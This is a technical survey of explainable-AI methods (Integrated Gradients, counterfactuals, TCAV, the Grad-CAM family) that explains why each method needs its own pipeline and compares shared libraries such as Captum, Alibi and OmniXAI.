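# The Proliferation of Explainable-AI Methods: Incompatible Pipelines and Their Costs for Maintenance and Comparison

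## Three kinds of explanation and how their number grew

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to show people why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Most modern models are hard to read directly. A neural network computes its output through long chains of simple arithmetic, and training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers in those chains. The network therefore contains no written reason for a refused loan or a flagged heart recording.

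A developer can avoid the problem by building a model simple enough for people to follow, such as a short decision tree. The alternative is to leave a complex model as it is and run a separate procedure on it after training, which produces a post-hoc explanation. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, sort these procedures by scope and by the models they work on. A local method explains one decision, while a global method explains the logic of the whole model. Some methods work on any model, and others need a particular type, such as a neural network.

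*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) traces the idea of explainable AI to 1958, when John McCarthy proposed AI systems that would reason in a formal language people could understand. Tools for looking inside neural networks appeared in the 1990s, mostly for debugging, and the abbreviation XAI dates from a 2004 paper. Schwalbe and Finzel connect the later surge of interest with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, and with a paper on explainable AI from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

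People want post-hoc explanations for different reasons. Developers want to find faults. Carmakers face safety standards, including a draft, ISO/TR 4804, which Schwalbe and Finzel say explicitly requires machine-learned components to be explainable. In cardiology, according to *ExECG* (Jang and Jo, 2026), clinicians want explanations in the chart format they already read, researchers need to rerun and compare methods, and regulators expect procedures they can audit.

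Other explanations are meant for the people affected by a decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) want an explanation to help these people understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result next time. Sources differ on whether European law entitles anyone to such an explanation. Wachter and colleagues hold that the GDPR contains no legally binding right to explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in a non-binding recital. Bodria and colleagues say the regulation introduces such a right, but note that legal scholars disagree.

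### Attribution

An attribution gives each input feature a number for its share in one output. A feature can be a pixel, a word or a column in a table of loan applicants. The obvious first idea is to use the gradient, meaning the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show with a one-feature network why this is not enough:

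$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The model's output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, so the model's only feature gets no credit for the output.

Their own method, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradient along a whole path instead of reading it at one point. The path starts at a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as a black image, and runs in a straight line to the actual input $x$. For a model $F$, feature $i$ receives

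$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-feature example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is one half and the distance travelled is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the rise in output between baseline and input. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property they call completeness. The attributions are therefore meaningful only relative to the baseline. With a baseline of 1 instead of 0, the same input to the same model would get an attribution of 0, because the output does not change between 1 and 2.

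With two features, the method has to divide the credit between them. Suppose the model returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). The first number is smaller all along the path, so Integrated Gradients credits it with the entire output of 1 and the second number with nothing. An alternative rule from game theory would split the credit evenly, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective". The method takes little compute. A program approximates the integral by evaluating the gradient at 20 to 300 points, and the network needs no modification.

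Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) describe an attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It passes the output score backwards through the network, and the relevance values in each layer add up to that score (*What is relevant in a text document?*). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced another attribution method, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It fits a simple, readable model to the behaviour of a complex one near a single prediction.

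For image networks, *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method of the same name that draws a coarse heatmap of the regions that mattered for a given class. It uses the gradients flowing into the last convolutional layer, which still keeps a rough spatial map of the picture. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which scores inputs by their difference from a reference state and needs only one backward pass. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which assigns each feature an importance value for one prediction using Shapley values, a game-theoretic rule for dividing a joint gain. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one solution in a broad class of additive methods has a certain set of desirable properties.

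There are so many methods partly because each attempt to fix a flaw in earlier methods produced a new one, while the earlier ones stayed in use. DeepLIFT was designed to provide a signal even where the gradient is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues accepted that aim but objected that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, so they designed Integrated Gradients to avoid this.

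### Counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input for which the model would have given a different, specified output. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who learns that the bank refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have offered it at £45,000. The explanation does not describe the model's internal workings, which the applicant does not need to know.

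To find such a changed input, Wachter and colleagues hold the trained model $f_w$ fixed and search for an input $x'$ (here the altered case, not a baseline) that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f_w(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises any gap between the model's output for $x'$ and the target output $y'$. The second term penalises distance from the original input $x$. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and the program keeps raising it until the output is close enough to the target. Because this search can get stuck in a local minimum, Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative counterfactuals for the same case.

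The explanation depends heavily on the distance function $d$, as their law-school example shows. They trained a small network to predict students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the LSAT entrance exam. A prediction of 0 was average. For one white student with a GPA of 3.7 and an LSAT score of 48, the network predicted 0.54. What would have to be different for the prediction to be average?

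Using ordinary squared distance, and allowing race to take only its two coded values, the search returned a GPA of −1.6 and an LSAT score of 45.9. A negative GPA is meaningless. It came out because GPAs span a much narrower range than exam scores, which makes even a drastic change in GPA look small. Wachter and colleagues then switched to

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

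where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how widely feature $k$ typically varies in the data. This distance also tends to leave most features untouched. Now the answer was an LSAT score of 32.4 with the GPA unchanged. The student, the model and the target were the same in both runs.

For the two black students in the example, the counterfactuals changed race to white as well as raising the exam score, which is evidence that the model's predictions for them depended on race. However, a counterfactual that does not change race does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

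### Concept-based explanation

A concept-based explanation uses human-named properties, such as "striped", instead of single input features, such as pixels. Pixels are poor units for human reasoning because a zebra expert, for example, thinks about stripes, and no single pixel is a stripe. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced a concept-based method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

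The user collects example pictures of the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures. In some experiments, about 30 images were enough. The program feeds both sets into the network, records the activations at a chosen layer $l$, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, $v_C^l$, points toward the activations of striped images.

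For each zebra photograph $x$, the program then asks whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". If $f_l(x)$ stands for the activations at layer $l$ and $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network up to the score for class $k$, the answer is the directional derivative

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's examples, $X_k$, for which this number is positive:

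$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

If the "zebra" score rises for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the result is 0.8. A slight rise counts as much as a large one. This result describes a whole class, whereas Integrated Gradients and a counterfactual each describe one case.

Kim and colleagues warn that the procedure produces a direction for any set of pictures, even one with nothing in common. They therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, against different batches of random pictures, and keep a concept only if a statistical test shows that its scores differ from 0.5. The concepts that passed on two widely used image networks included red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

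### How many methods there are

Surveys of the field have counted different things, so their totals cannot be combined into a single figure. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) made the broadest systematic count in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They searched the titles of papers at twelve major computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". Of the 606 papers they found, 312 introduced an XAI method. The most common type of explanation was feature importance, which is close to what this report calls attribution, and most of the methods explained single predictions.

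The count of 312 includes models that are interpretable by design, so it overstates the number of post-hoc methods at those conferences. But the search would also have missed papers with none of the search words in their titles, such as the paper on Integrated Gradients, which appeared at one of the twelve conferences in 2017. The count excludes journals and other conferences.

*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 distinct counterfactual methods, 48 of which appeared in neither of two reviews from 2020. Only 7 of the 100 papers compared their method with another in a user study. Concept-based methods were fewer at the last count, in 2022, when *Concept Embedding Analysis* reviewed more than 30 approaches.

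Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, refer to "dozens" of attribution methods over the last decade. Of the 105 works they collected, 56 introduce a method, but they chose the works to build a taxonomy rather than to count every method, so 56 is best read as a minimum. Class activation mapping, the branch of attribution that includes Grad-CAM, has its own survey. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) found 57 papers on it since 2016. They excluded papers that only used such a heatmap, but included some that evaluate or analyse existing methods without adding a new one.

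The number of explanation methods has clearly grown a lot, but the rate of growth is uncertain because no survey tracks all three kinds over time using the same criteria. There are now so many surveys that Schwalbe and Finzel published a survey of more than 50 of them.

A large share of the new methods are small changes to old ones. Most members of the Grad-CAM family compute their heatmap for a class $c$ in the same way:

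$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $A^k$ is one of the network's internal maps of the picture and $w_k^c$ is its weight. Eshghi and colleagues observe that most papers in the family differ in how they estimate the weights, where in the network they take the maps from, and how they evaluate the result. Grad-CAM sets each weight to the average gradient of the class score over the map. Score-CAM uses no gradients. It masks the picture with each map and uses the network's score for the masked picture as the weight.

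Grad-CAM++ is much closer to the original Grad-CAM. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) replaced the plain average with a weighted combination of only the positive gradients, and reported better localisation of objects, including several objects of one class in the same picture. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, checked what the weighting formula does in practice. On VGG16, a widely used image network, nearly all the weighting factors for a sample picture lay between 0.48 and 0.53, and the factors also clustered around one half across 10,000 pictures. A constant factor doesn't change the finished heatmap, because the program rescales it. Lerma and Lucas conclude that Grad-CAM++ is for practical purposes Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero. They tested one network, and a few factors were extremely large, so the equivalence is approximate.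 The result still strongly suggests that setting negative gradients to zero, a one-line change, accounts for most of the improvement.

A later variant, *Smooth Grad-CAM++* (2019), averages the gradients over many slightly altered copies of the picture before applying the Grad-CAM++ formula. *MetaCAM* (2023) sorted 11 existing variants by how they compute their weights and proposed a new ensemble method.

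Methods with near-identical formulas can give different explanations, so users cannot safely ignore most of the variants. When Jang and Jo ran six attribution methods on a single heart recording, Grad-CAM and three others highlighted the same stretch of the waveform, while Grad-CAM++ highlighted a different one. This is consistent with Lerma and Lucas, who matched Grad-CAM++ to the positive-gradient version and not to the original, and it shows that dropping the negative gradients can change which part of the input is highlighted. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that even very similar counterfactual methods produce significantly different counterfactuals. The same paper notes that studies introducing a new method generally report better results than earlier methods on selected metrics, which are formulas that score an explanation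 on one quality. With enough metrics to choose from, nearly any new method can appear better than earlier ones.

Running these methods side by side is difficult in practice because each has its own pipeline, the steps that turn a model and an input into a displayed explanation. In May 2026 Jang and Jo, who work at a medical AI company in Seoul, complained that the rapid spread of XAI methods had led to "fragmented, method-specific pipelines that are difficult to maintain and compare systematically". They were presenting ExECG, their own shared framework for heart-recording models, but the problem extends well beyond cardiology. Researchers have proposed three compatible remedies: a common software interface for running the methods, shared tests for comparing them, and a clear statement of the question before anyone chooses a method.

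## Why each method comes with its own pipeline

Part of the incompatibility is mathematical. A method that requires gradients cannot run on a model that has none, however well its code is written. The rest comes from researchers' habits in writing, publishing and maintaining software. Users can easily confuse the two causes, because either way the code does not run on their model.

### What each method needs from the model

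LIME and KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, need only the model's outputs, so the model could be a neural network, a thousand decision trees or a service on someone else's server. To explain one picture, LIME divides it into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random selections of patches and records the model's output for each altered picture. It then fits a linear model to these results and uses each patch's coefficient as its attribution. This requires many model runs. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 altered inputs, but about 10 minutes for each prediction of Google's Inception image network.

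KernelSHAP follows nearly the same steps. As Lundberg and Lee show, a large part of the difference lies in how much each altered input counts in the fit. LIME gives more weight to inputs that stay close to the original, and the user sets how fast the weight falls off. KernelSHAP uses a fixed weight:

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of features and $|z'|$ is the number that the altered input $z'$ keeps. With four features, an input that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 1/4, and an input that keeps two has a weight of 1/8. Lundberg and Lee prove that with this weighting and no complexity penalty, the regression returns Shapley values, which LIME's usual settings do not produce. The two methods can therefore query the same model with the same altered inputs and return different numbers.

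Integrated Gradients needs a model's gradients as well as its outputs, which rules out decision trees. A tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every point and the method would give every feature a score of zero. With neural networks, the training software already computes gradients.

Grad-CAM and TCAV need access to the network's intermediate layers. The user names a layer, and the program reads its activations and the gradient of the class score with respect to them. In VGG and AlexNet, the two networks that *Grad-CAM* uses as examples, the last convolutional layer gives a heatmap of only 14 by 14 cells, which the program must enlarge to the size of the picture. TCAV ignores the spatial layout and flattens the layer's activations into one long vector. Layer names and shapes vary between networks, so a script for one model usually needs editing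 before it runs on another.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT go further and replace the rules by which a network passes information backwards. In a basic version of LRP, input $i$ of neuron $j$ receives

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ji}}{z_j + \epsilon}\,R_j$$

where $x_i$ is the input, $w_{ji}$ its weight, $z_j$ the neuron's total, $R_j$ the relevance that has reached the neuron, and $\epsilon$ a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a neuron has inputs 2 and 1 with weights 3 and −2, so its total is 4, and suppose its relevance is also 4. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the inputs receive 6 and −2. A common variant boosts the positive weights by a factor that the user chooses. If it doubles them, the same inputs receive 4.8 and −0.8. Both answers add up to 4, so the requirement that relevance add up does not decide between them.

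These rules also need information that ordinary training doesn't keep. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) gives the example of addition, $c = a + b$. The gradient with respect to $a$ and $b$ is 1 whatever their values, so PyTorch, a widely used neural-network framework, does not store them, but LRP needs both values to divide the relevance of $c$ between them. Existing libraries solve this by modifying the model. LxT, a library for transformers (the architecture behind most language models), requires its own altered copy of every model it supports. At the end of 2025 it supported a few model families, including Llama, Qwen and BERT. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the other main component of the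 architecture.

The mathematics of LRP requires special backward rules, but the need for a new copy of every model came from a design decision. Bodria and colleagues classify LRP as a method that works with any model, whereas Lee and Millan Arias describe it as one of the few well-known methods that do not. Lee and Millan Arias's own software largely reconciles the two descriptions. They wrote rules for 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of for whole layers, and these rules covered 99.92% of the 31,465 steps in 15 varied architectures without model-specific code.

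TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) describe in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, reads the structure of a decision tree: the feature and threshold at each split, the value at each leaf, and the number of training samples that passed through each branch. When a split uses a missing feature, the program follows both branches and weights them by those sample counts. In their example, a tree predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, with a quarter of the samples in each of the four groups. With neither symptom known, the expected risk is 20. Knowing that a patient has one symptom raises it to 40, and knowing that the patient has both raises it to 80. Averaged over the two orders in which the symptoms can become known, each contributes 30.

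KernelSHAP could approximate these values from outputs alone, so for trees, access to the model's structure serves to speed up the calculation. The number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature, so direct calculation is impractical for large models. Lundberg and colleagues used the tree's structure to compute exact values for 1,000 trees of depth 10 over 100 features in 0.08 seconds. SHAP also has versions for linear models and for deep networks, and the deep-network version builds on DeepLIFT's backward pass. The same definition of importance therefore has several pipelines, because each type of model allows a different shortcut.

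### What the user has to add

Running an explanation method usually takes more than access to the model. Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between attribution methods to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference the method compares with, which path it follows from that reference, how it samples altered inputs, and what quantity it passes back through the network. Each method involves only some of these choices, and its software often sets them by default.

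The right baseline depends on the data. For handwritten digits, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* uses an all-zero input because the background of the images is zero. For DNA, it uses the typical frequencies of the four letters, or averages the results over several shuffled versions of each sequence. Neither choice would make sense for the other kind of data, so a library that works on both cannot have one sensible default.

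Methods that remove features need a rule for filling the gaps. Suppose a model returns its second feature and ignores the first, but the two are always equal in the data. Both average 0, and both are 1 in the case being explained. If the program draws each missing feature independently, the second feature gets the full credit of 1 and the first gets nothing. If it fills the gaps with values that fit the known features, the first feature alone is enough to predict the output, and the Shapley rule gives each feature one half. Independent draws show which features the model uses, while fitted values also give credit to features that carry the same information. As Sarpong and Commey note, the two rules are sure to agree only when the features are independent.

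Counterfactuals need additional material when the input is a picture or a signal. Wachter and colleagues could search directly over exam scores and grades, but on a picture, the nearest input with a different output may differ from the original only by faint noise that means nothing to a person. A generative model trained to produce realistic examples keeps the search among plausible inputs. Jang and Jo point out that widely used explanation libraries do not supply such a generator for heart recordings, so they include one in ExECG. Similarly, Captum, a general library for PyTorch, contains the code for concept-based methods such as TCAV, but Jang and Jo note that users must collect the concept examples for heart recordings themselves. They put together a set from a public collection.

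The outputs do not match either. ExECG runs all three kinds of explanation through the same command but returns attributions as a dictionary, counterfactual signals as a tuple, and TCAV scores as a table with scores for each concept and layer. Attributions also differ in size. For a greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels, Integrated Gradients returns 50,176 numbers. Grad-CAM on VGG's last convolutional layer computes 196 and stretches them over the picture, and LIME may return weights for only ten patches.

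### One chest X-ray classifier, three pipelines

Suppose a hospital has a neural network that reads chest X-rays and estimates the probability of pneumonia. A doctor wants to know why the network flagged one patient, and the hospital's engineers suspect that it responds to the metal markers that technicians place beside the body. The table shows what each of the three kinds of explanation would require for this imaginary classifier.

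| | Integrated Gradients | Generated counterfactual | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Output, and its gradient with respect to the pixels | Output for every candidate picture, and usually gradients | Activations of a chosen layer, and the gradient of the class score with respect to them |
| Material to supply | The patient's X-ray and a baseline picture | The patient's X-ray and a generative model trained on chest X-rays | Example pictures of each concept (such as "metal marker"), random pictures, and a set of pneumonia X-rays |
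| Settings to choose | Class, score before or after softmax, number of steps | Class, target probability, penalty for distance from the original, stopping point | Class, concepts, layers, number of repeated runs, threshold for the statistical test |
| What it returns | A positive or negative number for every pixel | A new X-ray, with the model's output for it | A score from 0 to 1 for every concept and layer |
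| What the result describes | This patient's X-ray | This patient's X-ray | The class "pneumonia" as a whole |

The three columns have little in common besides the classifier. TCAV does not need the patient's X-ray, so it can help the engineers, but the doctor cannot use it to learn why the network flagged this patient. It also tests only the concepts that someone has collected pictures of, so if nobody collects pictures of metal markers, the results will not cover them.

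Choosing a baseline for Integrated Gradients takes medical judgement, although the method looks the easiest to set up. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for object recognition because black signifies the absence of objects, but on a standard chest X-ray, air also appears dark. The method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel receives a score of zero, however much the network relies on its darkness. This may do little harm for pneumonia, which shows up as pale patches, but it could hide the evidence of a collapsed lung, which shows up as a dark region of air.

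The counterfactual needs the most preparation, and it adds a second model, the generator, to the explanation. Jang and Jo used ExECG to generate a version of a healthy heart recording that a classifier would read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The classifier's probability for the condition rose from 0.0005 to 0.7712. The new recording showed recognised signs of atrial fibrillation, but they warn that such counterfactuals can also contain irregular shapes that the condition does not explain. In the hospital's case, an odd shadow in a generated X-ray could reflect something the classifier has learned or a flaw in the generator.

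A common interface can remove some of this work. *SWXAI* (2026), a library for space-weather forecasting, has a wrapper that converts inputs and checks their shapes before it calls a method. But someone still has to choose a fair baseline for an X-ray, or collect pictures of a concept if no collection exists.

### Habits that add to the differences

Researchers often write explanation code for the specific model they are working with. Jang and Jo describe an earlier toolkit for heart recordings, ECGxAI, whose explanation components fit the outputs of one particular model and are hard to reuse with others. Similarly, Leguy, Jean and colleagues (2025) report in *WebXAII* that researchers typically build their own interface for each study of how people use explanations, and usually do not share it.

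Missing code can also affect which methods a paper compares. The experiments in the 2017 DeepLIFT paper used the gradient multiplied by the input as a stand-in for LRP, partly because the researchers knew of no LRP code that ran on GPUs. The substitute was reasonable, since the original LRP rules give the same result, up to a scaling factor, without an adjustment for numerical stability.

Most explanation software was first built for images, and people working with other kinds of data have had to adapt it. In *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) looked for tools that explain classifiers of time series, such as heart recordings or audio. They searched GitHub in December 2025 and found 589 different projects, of which 115 remained after they removed those with almost no users. Only six of these supported time series, installed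 as a Python package, had adequate documentation and offered more than one method or metric. Many of the rejected projects never claimed to handle time series, so the fall from 115 to six does not measure neglect. But even the six that remained offered few methods made for time series. Of their 51 explanation methods, only 16 were designed for such data, and Quantus, the most popular of the six, included none of these among its 26 methods.

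Dependence on one machine-learning framework is a related problem. Hanussek, Kötter and colleagues (2021) tried to present four methods uniformly in *VitrAI*, a web service with three demonstrations: passenger complaints, photographs of cars and weather tables. LIME, which needs only a model's outputs, was the only method they ran on all three. They had difficulty making the implementations and the displayed results uniform, and they warned that users might have to retrain existing models to make them compatible with the explanation code. This barrier may have shrunk since then, because all six frameworks that Peter and colleagues reviewed work with PyTorch. Three of them work only with PyTorch, though, so the convergence does not help someone whose model is a forest of decision trees.

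Another likely cause is that academic careers reward a new method more than the upkeep of an old one. This is an inference, since none of the studies cited here measures it. It is consistent with the count by Nauta and colleagues, in which about half of the conference papers on explainability introduced a method, but the count does not cover what happened to the code afterwards. There is also some evidence of upkeep, since the six time-series frameworks averaged about 4.2 out of 5 for active maintenance. However, Peter and colleagues set out to exclude unmaintained projects, so the average is weak evidence about the hundreds they left out.

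### Hidden differences that can spoil a comparison

Two programs can run the same method on the same model without error and still differ in ways that the heatmap does not show. A setting often has no agreed value. The settings in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) were chosen by looking at representative examples, whereas *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists separate settings for faithfulness and for locating objects. Six things need checking before anyone attributes a difference between two explanations to the methods.

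- Preprocessing changes the meaning of later settings. Many pipelines rescale pixel values before the model sees them. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, has a noise level of 0.15 in both of the papers just named. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* the figure is in rescaled units, and in *Playing the network backward* it is a fraction of the input's range. If the rescaled values span 4 units, the second setting adds four times as much noise as the first.

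- The score can come from before or after softmax, the function that turns a network's raw class scores into probabilities. LIME explains probabilities, while Grad-CAM and TCAV use raw scores. The DeepLIFT paper illustrates the difference with a model that adds two inputs and squeezes the sum into a probability with the sigmoid function. With a baseline of zero and inputs of 50 and 0, the first input gets a credit of 0.5. With inputs of 100 and 100, each gets only 0.25, because the probability cannot exceed 1. If the method explains the raw sum, the first input's credit rises from 50 to 100 instead. Advice on which to use conflicts. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) suggests raw scores for Grad-CAM and probabilities for Integrated Gradients, while tests in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions*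 (2024) favoured the reverse.

- A baseline of zero is not always black. If preprocessing subtracts the average pixel value, zero stands for a medium shade. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image, and *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* uses zero after rescaling, so two studies can both report a "zero baseline" and mean different pictures.

- The number of samples affects how close a program gets to the quantity it is supposed to compute. For a translation network, Sundararajan and colleagues raised the number of steps in Integrated Gradients to as many as 1,000. Users can check the result by comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in output from baseline to input. LIME and SmoothGrad draw their samples at random, so two runs can differ even with identical settings.

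- Smoothing can take place inside the method or afterwards. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) blurs every map before scoring it, to soften the penalty for highlighting points just outside the correct brain region. ExECG can group scores into short stretches of time to make its charts easier to read. In either case, a reader who sees only the final map cannot tell how sharp the original was.

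- Taking absolute values erases the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. The order of operations matters too. If a pixel's red, green and blue channels have attributions of 2, −2 and 1, adding them first and then taking the absolute value gives 1, while the opposite order gives 5. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) takes absolute values for every method, because gradient methods return signed numbers and the Grad-CAM family does not. The backdoor benchmark does so only for gradient methods and leaves Integrated Gradients and the Grad-CAM family unchanged. In *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026), a study of heart recordings, this one step pushed a rank correlation between explanations below zero.

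## The case for one software interface

Developers of explanation libraries regard most of the incompatibility between methods as accidental. Two networks may expect the same heart recording with its dimensions in a different order, and two programs may use different names for the same step, though the mathematics of explanation requires neither difference.

Most methods need only a model's outputs, its gradients, or the activations and gradients of a chosen layer. A wrapper is code that can supply all of these through a standard set of calls, hiding the model's particular inputs and outputs. A method written for those calls then runs on any wrapped model that supports them. TreeSHAP and LRP fit less well because they need more from the model, although the work of Lee and Millan Arias suggests that even LRP can do without most of its model-specific code.

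### The arithmetic

Suppose a research group has ten models and wants to run twelve methods on each. If every method needs separate code for every model, the group has to write 10 × 12 = 120 connections. If the group instead connects each model and each method once to a common interface, it needs 10 + 12 = 22. Adding a thirteenth method then takes one new connection instead of ten. In general, $n$ models and $m$ methods need $nm$ connections without a common interface and $n + m$ with one.

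IBM Research ran into this problem with its library AI Explainability 360. It had added a common set of calls for models built in two neural-network frameworks, Keras and PyTorch, so that developers would not have to rewrite each explanation method for each framework. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) describes work with a financial institution that wanted to explain several types of model.

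The 120 is an upper limit, because some pairs are impossible. If four of the ten models are forests of decision trees and five of the twelve methods need gradients, 20 pairs are impossible and 100 remain. The 22 connections are likely to be harder to write, since a model's wrapper has to work with methods that the wrapper's author may never have used. Even if each took three times as much work as a direct connection, the total work would equal that of only 66 direct connections.

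A common interface stops saving work when there are few models. A researcher with one model and three methods needs three direct connections, but four pieces of code for a common interface. Writing explanation code for a single model is therefore a sensible choice for that researcher, though it leaves more work for whoever later wants to reuse the code. A library makes the common interface less work to adopt, because its developers have already fitted the methods to it and the researcher only has to wrap the model.

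*SWXAI* compares three explanation tasks done with and without the space-weather library of the same name. The tasks are Grad-CAM on magnetic maps of the Sun, occlusion (hiding parts of the input and recording how the output changes) on time series, and SHAP on a table of geomagnetic storms. The library reduced the explanation step from 12, 21 and 23 statements of user code, respectively, to two in each case. The attributions were identical, and the running times differed by less than two milliseconds.

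That is good evidence that a common interface need not change the results or make them slower to compute. The saving in code is less certain. The developers chose the tasks themselves, and the 21 statements include writing the occlusion method from scratch, because no existing library offered it for those classifiers. Much of the code that users no longer write has also moved into the library, where someone else has to maintain it.

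### Four general-purpose libraries

AI Explainability 360 dates from 2019. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), Arya, Bellamy and colleagues compared it with eight existing toolkits and considered it the most comprehensive across different ways of explaining. They modelled its calls on scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library whose models share a few standard commands. The toolkit's eight explanation methods were grouped into families, such as methods that explain one decision from the model's outputs alone, and a new method had to provide the calls required for its family.

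The library standardized the names of the calls much more than their arguments and results. The families left the arguments open, so each method could take whatever it needed, and the results kept their own formats. One method returned a list of rules, while another returned three items, the first an altered image. The library lacked LIME and SHAP at first, but by 2021 it included both through wrappers around their original implementations.

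Facebook's Captum (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) had a narrower scope but a more uniform interface. It offered only attribution methods for PyTorch models, all called in the same way, so developers could write many improvements once for the whole collection. For example, SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy inputs became a separate component that users can place around most other attribution methods.

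Captum can also spread the work over several graphics processors. Integrated Gradients with 2,990 steps on one picture took 41.6 seconds on one processor and 15.1 seconds on eight. For a method that removes features one at a time, the time fell from 140.4 to 22.0 seconds. But Captum left the choice of baseline to the user. Kokhlikyan and colleagues listed concept-based explanation as future work, and Captum later added one such method, TCAV.

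The software company Seldon designed Alibi for businesses that run models in production. In *Alibi Explain* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2021), the user creates an explainer, fits it to training data if the method requires it, and calls `explain`. Every method returns an object that contains the explanation and the settings that produced it. Klaise and colleagues describe the record of settings as an audit trail.

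The example in the Alibi paper explains why a model assigned an iris flower to a species. The explanation is a rule that the petal is more than 1.80 cm wide and the sepal at most 2.80 cm. The stored settings include a precision threshold of 0.95 and show that the user fixed no random seed, so a reader can tell that a rerun may not give exactly the same rule. The rule alone would not reveal this. Alibi's eight methods included attributions and counterfactuals but nothing concept-based, and the methods that needed gradients worked mainly with TensorFlow at first.

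Salesforce's *OmniXAI* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2022) had the broadest scope of the four, with one explainer each for tables, images, text and time series. The user gives the explainer a list of method names, the model, a function that prepares the input and, if necessary, a function that turns raw scores into probabilities. One command then runs all the listed methods that explain single decisions, and a dashboard shows the results together.

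One example is the sentence "What a great movie! if you have no taste", which a small network classified as positive. LIME and Integrated Gradients both gave the highest score to "great". A counterfactual generator produced versions of the sentence that the network classified differently, including one that replaced "great" with "terrible". All three explanations indicate that the network responded to a single word and missed the sarcasm.

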